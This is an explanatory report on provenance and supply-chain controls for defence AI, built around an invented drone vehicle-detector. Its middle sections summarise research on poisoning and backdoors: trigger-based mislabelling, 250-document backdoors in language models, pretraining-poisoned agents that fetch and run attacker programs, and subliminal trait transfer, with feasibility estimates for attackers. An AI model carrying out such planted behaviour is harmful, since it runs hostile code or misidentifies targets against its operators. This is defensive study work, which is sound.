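# Model provenance and supply-chain controls for defence AI: training data, update histories and hidden bias

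## What a defence AI system is made from and what a provenance record says

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers learned from examples, and only in small part from rules a programmer wrote. Armed forces use such models to pick out vehicles in drone imagery, sort intelligence, manage supplies and draft documents. They seldom build one from scratch. Usually a company trains the model on data the buyer has not seen and keeps changing it after delivery.

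Provenance is the documented origin of a dataset or model and the record of who has held and changed it. Supply-chain controls are the checks a buyer runs on that record, and on the files themselves, before and after deploying the model. Ordinary software needs these checks too, but engineers can also read its code to look for faults. A trained model's behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers, called weights, and engineers cannot reliably find a planted fault by inspecting them. The buyer therefore has to rely more on the model's history.

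### From raw images to a working model

This report uses the following example, which is not based on any real force, supplier or product, at every later stage from sourcing data to writing the contract. A force wants software that finds vehicles in drone imagery and identifies their type. Its contractor takes an openly published base model (one already trained for general use) and adapts it with 200,000 images. Of these, 120,000 come from the force's own sensors, 60,000 come from a commercial seller, and 20,000 are synthetic, meaning generated by software. A subcontractor labels the images.

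The model will learn only the vehicles, weather and terrain that somebody thought to include when collecting the images. A worker then labels each image by drawing a box round each vehicle and entering "tank" or "civilian lorry". The training program has no other information about what each vehicle is, so the model learns a wrong label as readily as a right one.

In training, the program shows the model an image, compares its answer with the label and computes a number $L$, the loss, which is larger the further the answer was from the label. It then shifts every weight $w$ slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller:

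$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size, and the fraction is the rate at which the loss changes as that one weight changes. The program repeats this over the whole dataset, many times. Every example therefore affects the weights, but the effects are all added together in the same numbers. The weights are a bit like a bank balance without the statement, in that each payment changed the total but can't be recovered from it. A developer who kept no list of the training data therefore can't get one from the finished file.

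The contractor starts from the published weights of a base model, which the publisher has already trained by this procedure on a far larger collection of its own. Fine-tuning repeats the procedure from those weights, using the 200,000 images. This takes much less data and computing than starting from random numbers, but the force may inherit whatever the model learned from the publisher's data, which neither the force nor the contractor has seen.

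Next the contractor packages the model by saving the weights to a file and bundling them with the code that loads them and prepares each incoming image. Some file formats hold only numbers, but others can carry code that runs when a user opens the file, so a package can do harm even if its weights are sound. At deployment, engineers install the package on a ground station or on the drone itself and choose settings, such as how confident the model must be before it reports a vehicle. The contractor may later update the system by retraining the model on new images, repairing the image-preparing code or adjusting the confidence setting. Any of these updates can affect what the analyst sees, but only retraining changes the weights.

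### Who supplies the parts

A different firm may be responsible for each step. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), part of the Australian Signals Directorate, listed the parts in guidance on AI supply-chain risks published in October 2025. On 5 March 2026 it reissued the guidance with partner agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, for which the National Security Agency signed. According to the summary of changes in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the revision added advice on quarantining outside data and testing how models perform. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence* is intended for organisations and staff that develop or deploy AI systems and components. It is general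 advice rather than a defence standard, and it leaves each organisation to decide which measures come first.

The guidance names six components: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. For a defence ministry the usual suppliers look roughly like this:

- **Training data** comes from the ministry's own sensors, from commercial sellers and from the open web. Labelling often goes to contractors, who may pass it on.
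- **Models** come from AI companies, either as a service or as openly published weights.
- **Software** is a mixture of freely available libraries and the products of defence integrators.
- **Infrastructure** mostly means the data centres of large cloud companies, or the ministry's own.
- **Hardware** comes from chipmakers, above all makers of the processors that do the arithmetic of training.
- **Third-party services** can be anything from data storage to running the whole system on the ministry's behalf.

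The categories overlap. In the invented case, the labelling subcontractor sells a service, but it delivers half of the training data. A force that filed the firm under "services" and checked only its network security would miss the more important question of how the firm decides on its labels.

The Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform that US forces use in many targeting operations, shows how the parts combine. It holds data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web, and its tools include language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms. In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) write that the data company Palantir owns the system and licenses it to the military, although public money paid for its development. They argue against this degree of outsourcing, but readers who disagree can still accept their observation that a military has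 limited means to inspect the models and data pipelines it depends on when it mostly rents access to them.

### How the US military obtains commercial models

The Department of Defense (DoD) has moved quickly from trial contracts to mass use. (The Trump administration has called it the Department of War since a 2025 executive order, but formally renaming it would need an act of Congress.) In July 2025 it announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025), a release from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, described this as a "commercial-first approach" and mentioned that DoD's existing data platforms, including Maven, already had AI models embedded in them. Staff could therefore be using a commercial model without ever having opened a chatbot.

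GenAI.mil followed in December 2025. This web portal offers commercial chatbots to DoD's more than three million military, civilian and contract staff. The department launched it with a version of Google's Gemini (War Department, 2025), and OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok models joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). By late September, more than two million people were using the portal in a single week, according to a senior official cited in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026).

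All three products run at Impact Level 5. DoD grades cloud environments by the sensitivity of the data they may hold, and level 5 is the highest grade for sensitive but unclassified information. The grade applies to where users' data is stored and gives no information about the data the supplier used to train the model.

On 1 May 2026, DoD announced agreements for classified work with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* covers deployment at Impact Levels 6 and 7 for "lawful operational use". Some reports count seven companies because Oracle joined the list later the same day (Breaking Defense, 2026). Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) noted that Amazon and Microsoft had long worked on classified networks, while Nvidia and the start-up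 Reflection, which make open models, were new to them.

A buyer of an open model can keep an exact copy of the weights and test it for as long as it likes, though it may never see the training data. If the supplier hosts the model, the buyer may have no file at all and receive only the model's answers.

Anthropic is missing from the May list. It wanted contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. DoD insisted on any lawful use, and early in 2026 it designated the company a "supply chain risk". A federal district judge found the designation unlawful in August 2026, but a second case is before the appeals court in Washington, and DoD treats the designation as still in force. The label can be confusing here because the dispute was about what the customer could do with the model, not about poisoned data or tampered files.

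The dispute affected provenance because it led DoD to start replacing the models inside working systems. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, DoD's under secretary for research and engineering, said in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved, including everything on Maven. Toh and Mullins, writing in late October, doubted that DoD had found an adequate replacement, but the press reports they cite for its difficulties date from March. An analyst on such a platform may see much the same screen after the switch, but the model behind it has a different origin, and test results for the old model do not carry over to it.

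Supplier names also change. Vincent's August report attributes Grok to xAI when describing the December 2025 plans and to Starshield AI when describing the launch. The Australian guidance notes that ownership can affect a model's performance or bias and may change over time. A record that gives only a company's name, with no date, becomes outdated when the name or ownership changes.

### What the record says, and on whose word

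Cut to its essentials, a provenance record for the invented vehicle model might read as follows.

| Entry | Whose word it rests on |
|---|---|
| 120,000 images from the force's drones, March to September | The force's own flight logs |
| 60,000 images from a commercial seller | The seller's statement about its sources |
| 20,000 synthetic images | The contractor's record of the software and settings |
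| Labels for all 200,000 images | The subcontractor's work log |
| Base model, with exact version and download date | The publisher's description |
| Fine-tuning run, with date and settings | The contractor's training log |

The second column matters most. The force can vouch at first hand for 120,000 of the 200,000 images, or 60% of the set. But a training example is an image together with its label, and every label came from the subcontractor, so the force cannot vouch at first hand for any complete example. Even a full record is a collection of statements by interested parties, and some of those statements are much easier to check than others.

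Lineage, which is distinct from provenance, is the chain of derivation that links a model to its base model, datasets and earlier versions. If the publisher of the base model announces next year that it has found a fault, the force can check the lineage of everything it has in service, see that the vehicle model descends from that base model, and know that it must retest it. A provenance record would instead show, for example, who held the 60,000 bought images between the sale and the training run.

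A file has integrity if it has not changed since a given moment. If the contractor delivers the model on Monday and the force installs it on Friday, an integrity check can show that the file did not change in between, but not whether it was any good when delivered.

### Hashes and signatures

The usual tool for an integrity check is a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the entire contents of a file. The same file always gives the same string, and even the smallest change to the file gives a quite different one. Under SHA-256, a widely used method, the word "hello" gives a string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. The full string has 64 characters however large the file is, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same string. The force can therefore compare 64 characters instead of billions of weights.

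A hash does not show who produced a file, and anyone who can swap the file on a website can probably swap the hash printed beside it. A digital signature lets a buyer check that the file came from the supplier. The supplier holds a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. To sign the file, the supplier calculates its hash and combines it with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed this exact file, and nobody can feasibly forge a valid signature without the private key. The check is reliable only if the supplier keeps the private key secure and the buyer is sure that the public key belongs to the supplier.

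Neither tool can detect changes made before hashing or signing. The Australian Cyber Security Centre states that such methods verify data against its source and miss any changes made before publication. If the subcontractor's labels were corrupt when the contractor trained on them, the contractor will sign a corrupted model, and the signature will be valid. The Centre describes lineage tracking and data provenance as stronger methods that would expose every change since a dataset's creation, but says they are still in development.

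### Poisoning, accidental bias and ordinary error

Provenance matters most when a model goes wrong and somebody has to work out why. Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to change how the resulting model behaves. For example, a worker at the labelling firm might mark every military lorry of one type as civilian. Accidental bias is a skew in the data that nobody intended. The invented force's own images run from March to September, so unless the bought and synthetic images fill the gap, the model will have been trained on few images of snow and may miss vehicles in it. Ordinary errors have no significant pattern, such as when a tired worker clicks the wrong box, a lens is dirty, or a tank and a tractor look alike from 3,000 metres.

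An overall test score may not separate these. Suppose the contractor tests the model on 1,000 images, 50 of which show snow. The model gets 930 of the other 950 right, but only 20 of the 50 snow images. The report correctly gives an overall accuracy of 95%, but the model failed on three in five snow images. This is an example of hidden bias, a systematic skew in a model's errors or advice that its overall scores do not show.

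The skew could equally be deliberate. The Australian guidance lists low-quality or biased data under a separate heading, as "not an intentional attack", but also includes bias among the possible effects of poisoning. The two cases differ in intent, which the buyer can't determine from the weights but needs to know to decide what to do next. If the cause is a gap in collection, the contractor can add winter images and retrain. If someone planted the fault, everything else they delivered is also suspect, and the force needs a record of who they were.

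## How poisoned training data changes a model

Training shifts the weights towards whatever lowers the loss, and a false pattern in the data can lower it just as well as a true one. Suppose that 300 of the invented force's 200,000 images show a tank with a blue diamond on its roof, and that all 300 carry the label "civilian lorry". The overall loss is the average of the losses $\ell_i$ on the $N$ individual images, and it splits into two parts:

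$$L = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{clean}} \ell_i + \sum_{\text{poisoned}} \ell_i\right)$$

The poisoned part has only 300 terms out of 200,000, or 0.15%, but the clean images don't counteract it because none of them shows a blue diamond. If the 300 wrong labels were on tanks picked at random, thousands of similar tanks with correct labels would push the weights back the other way. Here, the model can learn that a blue diamond means a lorry without getting any clean image wrong. This is a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger.

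Ordinary tests probably won't reveal the backdoor. If the force tests the model on 1,000 new images, none with a diamond, the model scores the same with or without the backdoor. If the contractor instead sets aside 1,000 of the original images for testing, one or two will probably show the diamond, but their labels are also wrong, so the test counts the model's wrong answer as right.

### Damage, skew and backdoors

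The Australian Cyber Security Centre distinguishes three kinds of poisoning by their effect. Availability poisoning makes the whole model worse. Targeted poisoning adds a bias or weakens the model on one category, as with the mislabelled military lorries described earlier. Backdoor poisoning lets the model behave normally until the trigger appears. An overall test score will usually reveal availability poisoning if it is bad enough to matter, but the score can hide targeted poisoning, just as it hid the failures on snow. Testers can find a backdoor only if they come across the trigger.

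Availability poisoning also differs in how it depends on quantity. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies it in language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The usual measure of how well they do this is perplexity, which for a text of $n$ tokens is

$$P = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was about as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The paper relates the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, $\Delta$, to the poisoned share of the training data, $\epsilon$:

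$$\Delta(\epsilon) \approx C\,\epsilon^{a}$$

The exponent $a$ varies with the model and with how long it has trained. If $a$ were 0.5, cutting the poisoned share to a quarter of its original level would halve the damage. Adding clean data therefore helps against this kind of attack, but the evidence on backdoors is different.

### From expired websites to 250 documents

Developers first pretrain a language model on huge amounts of text, then post-train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Much of the pretraining text comes from the open web, where anyone can publish.

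In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed how an outsider could poison training data. Some well-known image datasets are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can change what later users download from it. *AI Data Security* (2025), an information sheet that the US National Security Agency wrote with partner agencies, reports that about $1,000 would buy enough control to poison many such datasets, and that $60 would be enough for one of them. Wikipedia publishes copies of itself at known times, so someone who edited pages just before a copy was made could have affected as much as 6.5% of it.

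Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, then tested whether poison from pretraining would outlast post-training. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, three of their four attacks did. An attack that made the model produce gibberish persisted even at 0.001%. (LLM stands for large language model.)

If an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the training data, large models would be fairly safe because they train on more text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, a tenth of a per cent is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the next study.

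Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of computing power. They also trained more models at the two smaller sizes with half and double that amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models.

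The planted behaviour was gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure it, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, although the largest model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

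The blue diamond example suggests why the number of poisoned documents might matter more than their share, since extra clean text does little to contradict a rule about a phrase it never contains. Souly and colleagues offer a related hypothesis, that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps that include poison, but they leave it for others to test. Their result also complicates the NSA sheet's advice to add clean data until it outnumbers the poison and the model "forgets" it. The sheet limits this advice to cases with few poisoned examples, but those surely include 250 documents among billions of tokens.

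Two further sets of experiments gave a similar pattern. In one, Souly and colleagues taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they poisoned the fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B, an openly published model from Meta, so that it would comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The study did induce a more harmful behaviour, but only by poisoning the fine-tuning data, which is usually much harder for an outsider to reach than the web.

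Souly and colleagues did not assess whether backdoors planted during pretraining would survive realistic post-training. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean text, its backdoor slowly weakened. In its account of the work, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models above 13 billion parameters or for behaviours such as writing insecure code. Later summaries have dropped some of these limits. The trade publication ExecutiveGov, for example, tells defence readers that 250 documents posted online can put a backdoor in a model "of any size". The researchers tested models only up to 13 billion parameters, and they put the documents directly into the training data rather than posting them online.

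### Harmful actions and clean post-training

In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues studied a more harmful behaviour, and whether it survives post-training, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. The planted behaviour was to fetch and run a program chosen by the attacker. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent, a model that runs commands on the user's computer.

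The backdoor survived, and with a trigger that a user's own request might naturally contain, the largest agent issued the harmful command on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. With a rare trigger that an attacker would have to put in front of the agent, the largest agent issued it on only 10.5%. The poisoned agents never issued the command on a standard set of harmless requests. Poisoning also did not lower their general abilities. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on a group of standard tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

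The percentages need careful interpretation because Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if any one of 32 attempts produced the command. An agent that produced it on only 8% of single attempts could score 92.7% on this measure. They argue that a working agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once, which seems a fair reason to use the measure for estimating risk.

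They also tried much less poisoned data, using the rare trigger. At the lowest rate, 2,500 short documents totalling about 500,000 tokens, the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts. The 250 documents in the 2025 study contained slightly less poisoned text but had a much stronger effect. The experiments differ in several other ways, and the low-rate result comes from one training run, but it is still a good reason not to assume that 250 documents will be enough for any behaviour an attacker might want. Every run used the same amount of training text, so the results can't show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents mattered.

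Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found more reassuring evidence on whether poisoning survives fine-tuning. They poisoned models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to favour one company over a competitor. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while a model of 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. The planted preference therefore faded more in larger models, unlike the planted command, which got stronger with model size. Perhaps ordinary fine-tuning examples tend to even out a general preference but leave a rule about a trigger in place because they never contain the trigger. This is only a guess, and both teams studied models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

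### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The attacks described so far depend on training examples that contain the false lesson, even if nobody notices it. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, one model passes a trait to another through data with no apparent connection to the trait, so such examples don't seem to be necessary.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They delete any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. The student may answer "cat" much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

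The likely explanation is that the instruction slightly alters which numbers the teacher picks, and a student that starts from the same weights can learn to imitate those choices through a change to those weights that also makes it favour cats. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) supports this with a small, 160-million-parameter model. Artificial number lists retained between 40% and 92% of the effect of the teacher's own lists, which suggests that much of the signal is in how often each number occurs.

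How easily this could happen outside the laboratory is in dispute. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on a common shortcut called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Instead of changing a whole table of original weights $W_0$, LoRA leaves it fixed and trains a small addition:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are two narrow tables of new weights, the rank $r$ is their width, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly they affect the model. The effect was weak when the rank was very low or very high, and it vanished when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student trained to prefer wolves named them in 50.4% of answers with the same system prompt as in training, but in 12.9% with an empty one. The original model named them in 8.9%.

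Transfer also depends on the models used. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reported meaningful transfer by the usual method in only one of four models. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the effect almost disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. However, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, reported a modified form that passed between model families and depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the basic result to models with 2 to 7 billion parameters that handle images as well as text, and found that transfer grew stronger with more data from the teacher.

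This matters for synthetic data because developers often use one model to write training examples for another. Even if a reviewer reads every example and finds nothing wrong, the examples may still carry something over from the model that wrote them. If ordinary 3D graphics software made the 20,000 synthetic images in the invented case, subliminal learning isn't a concern for those images, because the software isn't a teacher model, though they may still be unrealistic. A bigger concern would be a labelling firm that drew its boxes with a model derived from the same base model as the contractor's. The published experiments concern preferences for animals, faces and the like, and it is uncertain whether a fault in recognising vehicles would transfer in the same way. But the contractor can easily record which model generated or labelled each item, and without that record nobody could later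 check whether the two models were related.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, is probably the best-documented attempt to influence models through their training data. It has published millions of pieces of propaganda with the help of AI tools. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* warns that models will keep repeating this material if developers don't exclude it from their training data. It also notes that Wikipedia pages have cited the network, so blocking the network's own sites may not keep out all of its claims.

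Pravda articles can influence a chatbot's answers by two routes. The chatbot may find a page through a web search and cite it, which the operator can stop by blocking the site. Or the text may become part of the training data and affect the model's weights, which is much harder to undo. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) looked for evidence of the training route in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. It found 37 English-language Pravda articles there in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Even against a single monthly crawl of about 2 billion pages, 40,000 is only 0.002%, though the share would be higher on subjects that few others write about.

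No one yet knows whether any model learned from those pages. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, but its training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed. The lab therefore tried older material. It gave the model the opening of a January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about alleged biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model did not reproduce articles from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites.

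The report's claim that training data "has already been compromised" is true in the limited sense that the archive contains propaganda and at least one model memorised some of it. A model doesn't necessarily learn every text in the archive. The test also measured only whether a model could recite an article from its first sentence, not whether it would present the article's claims as fact when a user asked about Ukraine.

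In its supply-chain guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre treats it as confirmed that adversaries already poison AI training data. It cites an earlier joint publication, apparently the NSA sheet of May 2025, which the centre helped to write. That sheet says, in the present tense, that malicious actors use data poisoning to corrupt the learning process. However, its passages on poisoning only describe the threat in general terms and summarise the 2023 research, without naming an attacker, victim or incident. The agencies may have secret evidence, but the public source contains only a warning. The Australian guidance adds that other research from 2025 found several organisations had been victims, but does not name them.

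There appears to be no public case of poisoned training data in a fielded military system. ExecutiveGov, writing to promote a defence conference, cites the commercial models on GenAI.mil as a reason for concern, but its military example is a hypothetical from the Modern War Institute at West Point, in which an adversary changes how vehicles look in the images used to train a target-identification system. The lack of a public case is weak evidence of safety, since a ministry would have good reason to keep one secret and an unused backdoor might never be discovered. Without a public case, estimates of the danger to military systems rest on laboratory work and on reasoning about who could access the data.

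### Could an attacker reach the data?

Sceptics first question whether attackers can get access to the training data. A company that chooses its sources, or a ministry that films its own training images, gives outsiders little opportunity to poison the data. Attackers also can't see how a developer will filter the data or train the model afterwards. Anthropic itself argues that the attacker's main difficulty is getting any particular text included at all, rather than the exact number of documents. An attacker sure of getting one web page into the training data could make that page longer.

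In practice, the filtering does keep some text out. DFRLab found that many pages from Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network, had reached Common Crawl without their text, because the sites loaded it in a way the archive's software doesn't capture. Graf and colleagues examined online adverts as a way to poison training data and found that they failed for much the same reason.

Comment sections did better. Graf and colleagues checked 181,857 web pages and simulated the rest of the process, without posting anything on real sites. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages. Of those comments, 71.9% survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of the surviving ones passed a realistic set of quality filters. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data:

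$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

That is about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to try roughly 190,000. The researchers think automated posting could manage this. But their comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might have much less effect than 250 documents did. Platforms' defences against mass posting could further reduce the attacker's chance of success.

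Not knowing how a model is trained seems to be a smaller obstacle for an attacker. Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the model's design or its later training, and the backdoor still worked. On present evidence, an outsider could probably get some text into the training data of a model that uses open web crawls. It is much less certain that they could make a commercial product do something specific and harmful this way, because nobody has publicly demonstrated the whole attack, from planting text on a web page to changing how a deployed product behaves.

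Closed data is harder for strangers to reach, but many people still handle a defence dataset. Souly and colleagues point out that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an adversary might infiltrate, and that researchers have studied this route less. In the invented case, the labelling firm handles all 200,000 images. At 20 seconds an image, one worker could mark 300 military lorries as civilian in an hour and 40 minutes, without knowing anything about the training program. The force's control over its own images also wouldn't protect the base model.

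## Choosing, recording and screening training data

Before training merges everything into the weights, each image is still a separate file that somebody can trace, examine or delete. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises that preventing problems with data is often more effective than detecting them. For the invented vehicle model, the work would go in this order:

1. Decide what the model must recognise, and in what conditions.
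2. List the possible sources of suitable data.
3. Check each supplier, its owners and the people who label the data.
4. Record the data's origin, collection method, dates and rights, and what anyone has done to it since.
5. Hash the data on receipt.
6. Put it in quarantine.
7. Screen it there.
8. Release it to training under a version number.

Hashing comes before quarantine and screening so that the force can tell if a file changes during them.

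Much of this procedure follows the data security sheet that NSA and its partners released on 22 May 2025. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), a notice from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), encourages defence contractors and the owners of national security systems, among others, to read the sheet. The sheet is advice, so an armed force that wants its suppliers to follow it has to ask them to.

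### What the task needs and where the data could come from

The force should write down what the model has to cover before it looks at what data is available. It might require 2,000 images of every vehicle type, with minimum numbers for snow, dusk and partial cover. The force would see at once from this list that it needs winter images from elsewhere, because its own 120,000 images run only from March to September. The NSA also advises against any overlap between training and test images, which is much easier to prevent before anyone has mixed the files.

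Images from the force's own sensors are the easiest to trace, because flight logs record the aircraft, place and time. But the images cover only the places where the force flies, and a fault in one camera can spoil thousands of them. Counting the images by month, place and aircraft will expose most gaps in coverage and many camera faults. The counts won't reveal an insider who swaps files, so the force also has to restrict and log access to the stored images.

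Purchased images can fill gaps quickly, but the seller may be reselling other firms' images and know little about them. Warning signs include missing dates, a seller who can't name the camera operator, and the same picture appearing twice under different descriptions. Near-duplicates can make a dataset look more varied than it is, and NSA points out that they are harder to find than exact copies.

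Data from the public web is cheap and varied, but many of its pictures of military vehicles were taken from ground level at parades and museums. To guard against the expired-domain attack described earlier, NSA advises curators of web datasets to supply a hash for every item, and users to discard any download that doesn't match. A raw web crawl has no earlier curated copy to compare with, so the agency suggests accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. That makes poisoning harder, but an operator with many sites, such as the Pravda network, might be able to post the same pair on enough of them to pass the check. The agency recommends that organisations without the resources to vet web-crawled data avoid it for now.

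Synthetic images can show rare conditions, and graphics software can label them exactly because it sets each vehicle's position. But they may look subtly wrong, which becomes apparent when a model trained on them does well on other synthetic images and badly on real ones. If an AI model generated them, they might also carry traits from that model that no reviewer can see, as in the subliminal learning experiments. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to prefer real data or give it more weight, but elsewhere suggests replacing sensitive material with synthetic data. A force can't fully follow both pieces of advice if its best imagery is secret.

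Data captured in operation matches the model's actual work better than any other data, but the enemy partly controls what the drones record and can put out decoys. If the contractor also uses the model's own answers as labels for retraining, a vehicle that the model missed enters the new dataset as empty ground, and the next version learns to miss it too. The force can check for this by having people relabel a random sample without seeing the model's answers. NSA advises handling operational data as strictly as the original training data. Its rule of thumb is that gradual changes suggest ordinary drift (a slow shift in what the system encounters) and sudden ones suggest an attack, although a dormant backdoor causes neither kind of change.

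### Checking the supplier and its labellers

Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, proposes checks on data suppliers similar to those banks must make on their customers. An armed force would ask who owns the seller, whether the seller might be hostile or open to hostile influence, and how it protects its data. Sherman points out that encryption and access controls on collected data can't help if the data was bad before collection.

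NSA suggests that buyers consider requiring a formal certificate that a supplier's systems are free from known compromised data. A supplier that has never looked for any could honestly sign this. Buyers would learn more by asking what the supplier searched for, how it searched and what it found. NSA does say that suppliers should ideally give evidence of how well their filtering works.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises buyers to identify subcontractors, but neither its guidance nor the NSA sheet contains specific checks for labelling firms. Buyers can still ask who does the labelling, in which country, and whether the firm passes work on to others. They can also ask whether each worker has a separate account, so that the log shows who labelled what, and whether an AI model proposes the labels first and, if so, which one.

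The force can also limit one person's influence by having the firm split each vehicle type among many workers, so that nobody labels all the lorries. A second firm could relabel a random tenth of the 200,000 images without seeing the first answers, which would take about 111 hours at 20 seconds an image. If one worker had marked 300 military lorries as civilian, the sample would contain 30 of them on average. Some vehicles are hard to identify, so disagreement between the firms wouldn't prove bad intent. If the force's own instructions describe a vehicle wrongly, both firms will probably make the same mistake, and comparing their labels won't reveal it.

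### The source register

The force keeps what it learns in a source register, with one entry for each delivery of data. It could write the entries as datasheets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. NSA mentions a similar document, the data statement, which describes a dataset so that users can judge how far results will generalise and what biases to expect. Both work well for human readers, but software can't easily compare prose answers across hundreds of datasets.

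The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of companies, instead developed a set of standard fields for software to read. In March 2025 OASIS (2025), a standards organisation, announced a committee to develop the Alliance's work further, with support from Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and others. Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* is a talk by the committee's co-chair, Lisa Bobbit of Cisco, who sets out the eight areas that the Alliance considers essential. For the 60,000 bought images, they might look like this:

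| Area | Entry in the register | What the force can check for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Seller, its owners on the day of sale, and each camera operator | Company records; a call to the operators |
| Lineage | Seller cropped the images and removed duplicates | A few uncropped originals |
| Legal rights | Licence for military training use | The licence |
| Privacy and protection | Seller blurred faces; force stores the images as sensitive | A sample of images; its own access logs |
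| Recency | November to February | Snow, leaves and length of shadows |
| Data type | Colour photographs from drones | The files |
| Intended use | Training a vehicle detector | The contractor's training log |
| Restrictions | No resale; no use for identifying people | The contractor's access and sharing records |

The third column, which isn't part of the standard, is included because software can check that every field has an entry but not that the entry is true. For example, software will accept a false date if it is in the right format.

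*Frequently Asked Questions*, a page from an unofficial implementation, counts 22 fields in version 1.0.0 of the Alliance's standard. OASIS has since produced its own draft, dated 7 May 2026. *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) set 12 June as the deadline for comments. A contract that requires "the OASIS standard" should therefore name the version.

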